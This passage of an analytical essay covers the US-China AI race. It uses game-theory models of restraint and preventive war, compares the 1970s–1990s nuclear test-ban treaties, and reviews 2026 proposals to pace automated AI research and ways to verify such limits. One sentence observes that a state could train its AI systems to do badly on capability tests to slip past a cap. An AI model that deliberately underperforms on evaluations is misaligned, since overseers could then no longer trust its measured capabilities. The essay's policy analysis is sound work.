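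Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again in each round until one of them succeeds, and benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain there if success in any one round is unlikely and careful development brings large benefits while they wait. A country that believes a breakthrough is close has less to lose by breaking its word. The model assumes that the countries are equally able and equally well informed, and leaves out the chance that the second to succeed could benefit from the first one's mistakes. In the model's terms, hawks and doves disagree about the size of *c* and of *A* − *B*, but the model does not estimate either.

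Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two countries are in such a race yet. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling China advanced chips. They worry that talk of a race, much of it from technology companies, could persuade China to start one.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

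If fast shifts cause wars, slower research should be safer, and most of these writers think so. The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees. She sees the main danger as a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence arrives, according to the editors' summary of her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. During that period, governments don't know what their rivals have or intend and can easily miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten the period and give everyone a clearer idea of what to expect. Artificial general intelligence might also help governments predict one another's behavior once it arrived.

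The strength of this argument depends on how speed changes the yearly risk. Suppose that ambiguity brings a 3 percent chance of war each year. The total risk is about 26 percent over ten years and about 9 percent over three, so a shorter wait is much safer. But if the faster pace triples the yearly risk to 9 percent, the total over three years is about 25 percent, and most of the benefit disappears.

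Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, gives reasons to expect a higher yearly risk. Competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and a state that believes its rival is about to neutralize its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on openness, which a race tends to destroy. Rendall and colleagues expect racing states to become more secretive. Research that is both fast and secret would combine the larger shift in power that Powell feared with the ambiguity that Kreps fears.

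### Why states fear some growing powers more than others

States don't fear every fast-growing country equally, so power can't be all that matters. Around 1900 Britain faced two rising industrial powers, Germany and the United States. It settled its quarrels with the Americans and let them dominate the waters around their own continent, while it prepared to fight the Germans. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threats, which depend on a country's strength but also on how close it is, its offensive forces and how aggressive its intentions seem. In a well-known example from 1995, Alexander Wendt wrote that 500 British nuclear weapons were less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones.

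The two-period example leaves this out because it assumes that every strong state will take all it can. Suppose instead that a contented state would let its rival keep 0.7 of tomorrow's stake no matter how strong the contented state became, and only a greedy state would press its advantage. The declining state, whose chance of winning is about to fall by 0.6, thinks its rival is greedy with probability *g*. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.7 × (1 − *g*) to the declining state, while war is worth 1.3. If *g* is 0.3, peace is worth up to 1.49, so the state keeps the peace. It fights only if *g* is above about 0.57.

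Purpose also enters the model of Abraham and colleagues through *B*, the value of coming second, which depends largely on what the winner does with its victory. If a country expects to receive 8 when it loses because the winner would be friendly, the gain from hurrying drops from 2.4 to 0.6, and a danger with a penalty of 2 is enough to make restraint possible. The same two countries with the same technology can therefore face either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a problem of trust, depending on how each expects the other to behave if it wins.

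Mearsheimer would reply that benign intentions may change. A government that is content while it faces strong rivals may want more once it can easily get it. This objection is serious, and more so for research acceleration than for economic growth, because a state that becomes dominant within a few years gives its neighbors little chance to watch how it behaves as it gains power. But uncertainty about the future does not make all states equally alarming. Democratic institutions, settled borders and a long record of leaving weaker neighbors alone are evidence about what a state will do later, even if none is proof. American officials who worry about China's technology and not about Taiwan's are using evidence of this kind.

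The example suggests that purpose matters most when the shift in power is large. If the declining state's power will fall by less than 0.3, it keeps the peace even when it is certain that its rival is greedy. If the fall is larger, its choice between peace and war depends on its estimate of the rival's purpose. A declining state that looked only at its rival's AI research could not improve that estimate, but it could still try to keep the shift small.

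## Agreements that limit the speed of research whatever its purpose

The most direct way for two states to keep the shift in power small is to agree to slow automated AI research itself. Inspectors would check how much of it a state does, or how fast, and nobody would have to decide whether it serves defense or offense. Governments once had a similar problem separating peaceful nuclear explosions from military ones. They spent two decades trying to allow the peaceful ones, then agreed to ban all nuclear explosions.

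### The peaceful nuclear explosion

From the late 1950s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals, hollow out underground storage and free natural gas from rock. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred such charges, a few of them to put out burning gas wells. The explosives worked like bombs, so weapon designers could also learn from each blast.

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Many governments doubted the label, but even an inspector who had watched the engineers assemble the device could not have proved it false. India's leaders may not have settled the purpose themselves, since they did not build an arsenal for more than a decade. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had directed the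 work, compared the device to a gun, which is still a gun when fired at the ground, and said it was a bomb.

That July the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The agreement did not cover peaceful explosions, so either side could have tested a larger weapon and said it was for excavation. A second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion, so calling an explosion peaceful no longer allowed a state to make it larger. A series of charges could add up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could measure each one, and for the larger series the host had to admit observers.

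The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and prohibited every nuclear explosion. Until the last months of the talks, China insisted on an exception for peaceful explosions. As a compromise, the treaty allows a later conference to reopen the question, but only by consensus, and any amendment must rule out military benefits. It is hard to see how an amendment could do that, because an explosion yields the same knowledge whatever its purpose.

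### What made the rule checkable

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and seismologists in other countries can usually tell its waves from those of an earthquake. The explosion may also leak radioactive gases that chemical explosives do not produce. The treaty's monitoring network has about 300 stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and traces of radioactivity. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Because most of the evidence can be detected from abroad, a state can accept this monitoring without opening its weapons laboratories.

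A limit of zero is also much easier to check than the 150-kiloton limit, which required observers to measure an explosion as well as detect it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that limit. Many seismologists replied that the rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so the same explosion looked larger. The two countries measured each other's tests on site in 1988, and both treaties took effect in 1990. Even with a limit of zero, very small explosions can escape detection. In 2019 the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting some.

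The American government began Project Vela in 1959 to develop ways to detect nuclear tests. Four years later, a treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites Vela as a model and wants the Pentagon's research agency to start a similar program for AI.

The 1996 treaty is not in force because it still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, in the quarter century after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea openly set off a nuclear explosion. A clear rule that outsiders can check may restrain states before it legally binds them, though the countries that had tested most also had the least need for further tests.

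### Proposals to pace AI research

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request was that the United States support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter had 1,134 signatures at first and 1,376 about two weeks later. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Deseret News (2026) overstated this request by describing the letter as a plea to slow down until people can be sure of controlling AI.

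One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and safety work was falling behind. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Chan and colleagues and IFP offer longer lists of measures for governments.

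| Proposal | What it would limit | What it would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Nothing specific |
| Amodei | The rate of unchecked progress, and how soon a new model may help build the next | Training and safety practices, to evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Chan and colleagues | Possibly how far capabilities may rise in a given period; data centers could also pause particular research jobs | The share of research AI does, the pace of progress, how companies divide research spending, and incidents |
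| IFP | Only automated research that passes a threshold of severe risk | Measures of progress and automation, the use of computing by task, risk management and incidents |

None of these limits depends on whether the research is for attack or defense, but they would slow it in different ways. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei's speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. This would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. Even if its AI systems did everything else instantly, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait.

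Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. That would permit 26 rounds a year, far more than any company manages today, so the rule would matter only if research accelerated to an extreme degree. A wait also does not limit how much each round achieves, or cover improvements that developers make without training a new model.

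A cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period would address the shift in power more directly. It would spread the shift over several steps, which was enough to prevent war in the three-period example. But someone would have to measure capabilities, and a state that wanted to exceed the cap could train its systems to do badly on the tests.

IFP would slow only some of the work. If a company passed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into applications, safety research or defenses. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP would also leave most disclosure about progress and automation voluntary, and would legally require reports mainly on incidents and risk management. Voluntary figures from a company would give a rival government only weak evidence that the state as a whole was keeping to a limit.

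### What the United States and China have agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led talks on AI between the United States and China in September 2026. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for serious AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, notes that they did not give a starting date or explain which incidents would count or what each side would share.

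In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would take place on November 27. All these reports predate that round, so they show only what the governments planned to discuss. On November 30, Amodei credited the White House with the incident hotline and with encouraging further cooperation, but he mentioned no limit on research.

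A hotline would help if, say, one country's AI systems accidentally attacked the other's networks, since a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. It would not slow either country's research or show how fast that research was moving. IFP suggests using the dialogue to draw up shared guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. That would be modest progress, but Soviet and American experts also compared methods of detecting nuclear tests in 1958, years before their governments agreed on any ban.

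Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's first call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### What accepting a limit would reveal

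Security seekers and expansionists both want faster AI research, but they may disagree about whether to accept a limit that also binds their rivals. Under such a limit, a security seeker gives up some growth and some medicines but no longer has to fear that a rival will leave it behind. An expansionist that expects to win the race gives up the same benefits and also its chance to dominate the others.

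Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mutual limit spares each state dangers worth 6 and costs it 4 in slower civilian progress. A security seeker gains 2 by accepting. For an expansionist, winning the race would be worth another 10, so with a probability *p* of winning it gains

6 − 4 − 10*p*.

It should accept only if *p* is below 0.2. Other considerations can change the answer for either type.

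| State | Danger avoided | Civilian progress given up | Other loss | Net gain from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker level with its rival | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Expansionist with a 50% chance of winning | 6 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Expansionist with a 10% chance of winning | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Security seeker that would be stuck in second place | 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Security seeker that fears what inspectors would learn | 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

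Willingness to accept the limit separates a confident expansionist from a security seeker that is level with its rival, but not every expansionist from every security seeker. An expansionist that expects to lose will gladly sign, because the agreement holds back the leader while the expansionist waits for a better chance. It gives up little by joining if the agreement allows withdrawal at six months' notice, as the 1996 nuclear test ban does. An observer should therefore give more weight to acceptance by a state that is ahead, or thinks it is.

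A state's acceptance of a limit is also less informative when the state no longer needs the limited activity. France and China carried out their last nuclear tests in 1996 and signed the test ban that September. By then the United States had conducted more than a thousand tests and could rely on their data and on computer simulation. A government that expected its AI research to stall for lack of chips could likewise accept a limit without giving anything up.

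### Cheating and refusal

An expansionist has another option, which is to sign and continue in secret while its rivals slow down. Suppose that an open race gives it an even chance of the prize of 10, so racing is worth 5. If it cheats without being caught, its chance rises to 80 percent. If its rivals catch it, they resume the race with allies behind them, and its chance falls to 20 percent. With a probability *k* of detection, cheating is worth

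8(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 8 − 6*k*.

This exceeds 5 whenever *k* is less than one half. An expansionist that faces a 30 percent chance of detection expects 6.2 from cheating, so it signs and cheats. At 60 percent it expects only 4.4, so it would rather refuse openly.

Verification therefore keeps the signatories' research slow and makes signing informative about their intentions. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is expansionist, and that 70 percent of security seekers would sign.

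| Quality of inspection | Expansionists that sign | Chance of expansionism if the state signs | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Poor | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If inspection is poor, both types of state sign, so a signature again fails to distinguish them. The agreement may then be worse than none, because honest states slow down while dishonest ones do not. If inspection is good, a signature is reassuring, but a refusal is weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems, because nearly half of the states that refuse in this example want only to be safe.

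A country's refusal to sign a treaty can be ambiguous, as India's was. India declined to sign the test ban in 1996, objecting that the treaty let the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals with no timetable for giving them up, and it tested weapons two years later. A country with two hostile neighbors, one of them already a nuclear power, could also have refused out of fear.

The American proposals for pacing AI would put China in a similar position. Amodei wants a slowdown that does not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he supports keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. IFP estimates the American lead at about eight months and hopes that export controls and other measures could extend it to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would give the United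 States time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. That may be so, but if China refused such terms, its refusal would reveal very little about its purpose. To learn more, the United States would have to offer terms that a frightened rival in second place could accept, which probably means letting China catch up somewhat.

A limit that works would be useful even if it revealed nothing about any state's intentions. If other states can keep a state's research slow, that state cannot gain a decisive lead this year, whatever it wants. States that cannot agree on such a limit may have to rely on threats to sabotage one another's data centers.

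### Defining, detecting and paying for a limit

The test ban prohibits a kind of event, and every state can agree on what counts as one, but automated AI research has no such clear boundary. Governments could limit the share of research that AI does, but a company could have an employee approve each step and count the work as human. They could limit computing power instead, but better software would allow more research within the same limit. IFP reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing power could do in two years what takes 100 times as much today. At the slower pace that Chan and colleagues assume, it could do what takes about 40 times as much. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would have to argue over it again each time.

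Because nobody wants to ban AI research altogether, any limit would resemble the 150-kiloton threshold on nuclear tests more than the test ban. Observers would have to measure the activity, and they couldn't do it with seismometers, as they can for nuclear tests. IFP describes several technologies that might make measurement possible. Metering a data center's power use could indicate what kind of job it is running. Secure chips could confirm how their owner uses them. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of computations to see whether the results match. They could also have a trusted AI system examine secret files, report only whether the state has broken the agreement, and then erase its own memory. None of these technologies is mature, and IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on the problem.

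Meters might not distinguish an automated researcher writing code from a chatbot helping a customer write code, because both are trained models in use. Training a large model may use power in a recognizably different way from serving customers, so a limit on experiments and training runs might be easier to check than a limit on the number of automated researchers. Inspectors would also need to know about every large data center, and IFP expects intelligence agencies to search for hidden ones through spying, satellite images and records of chip sales.

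Closer inspection could answer more questions but would also reveal more confidential information. Six researchers from METR have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. A government would presumably be more guarded with inspectors from a rival power than a company is with evaluators it has invited.

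Slowing research would also delay its benefits. Governments gave up very little when they banned peaceful nuclear explosions, because the American program had ended in the 1970s and the Soviet one in 1988. They could give up far more by slowing AI research. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die because of even a one-year delay. He still supports slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

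Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse its power to limit research, for example by holding back every company except one it favors. IFP's plan to move computing from risky research into applications would reduce what civilians lose, since hospitals and manufacturers could make more use of existing AI. Between rival states, however, the plan depends on distinguishing an AI system that serves a hospital from one that is building its successor, which may not be possible with meters.
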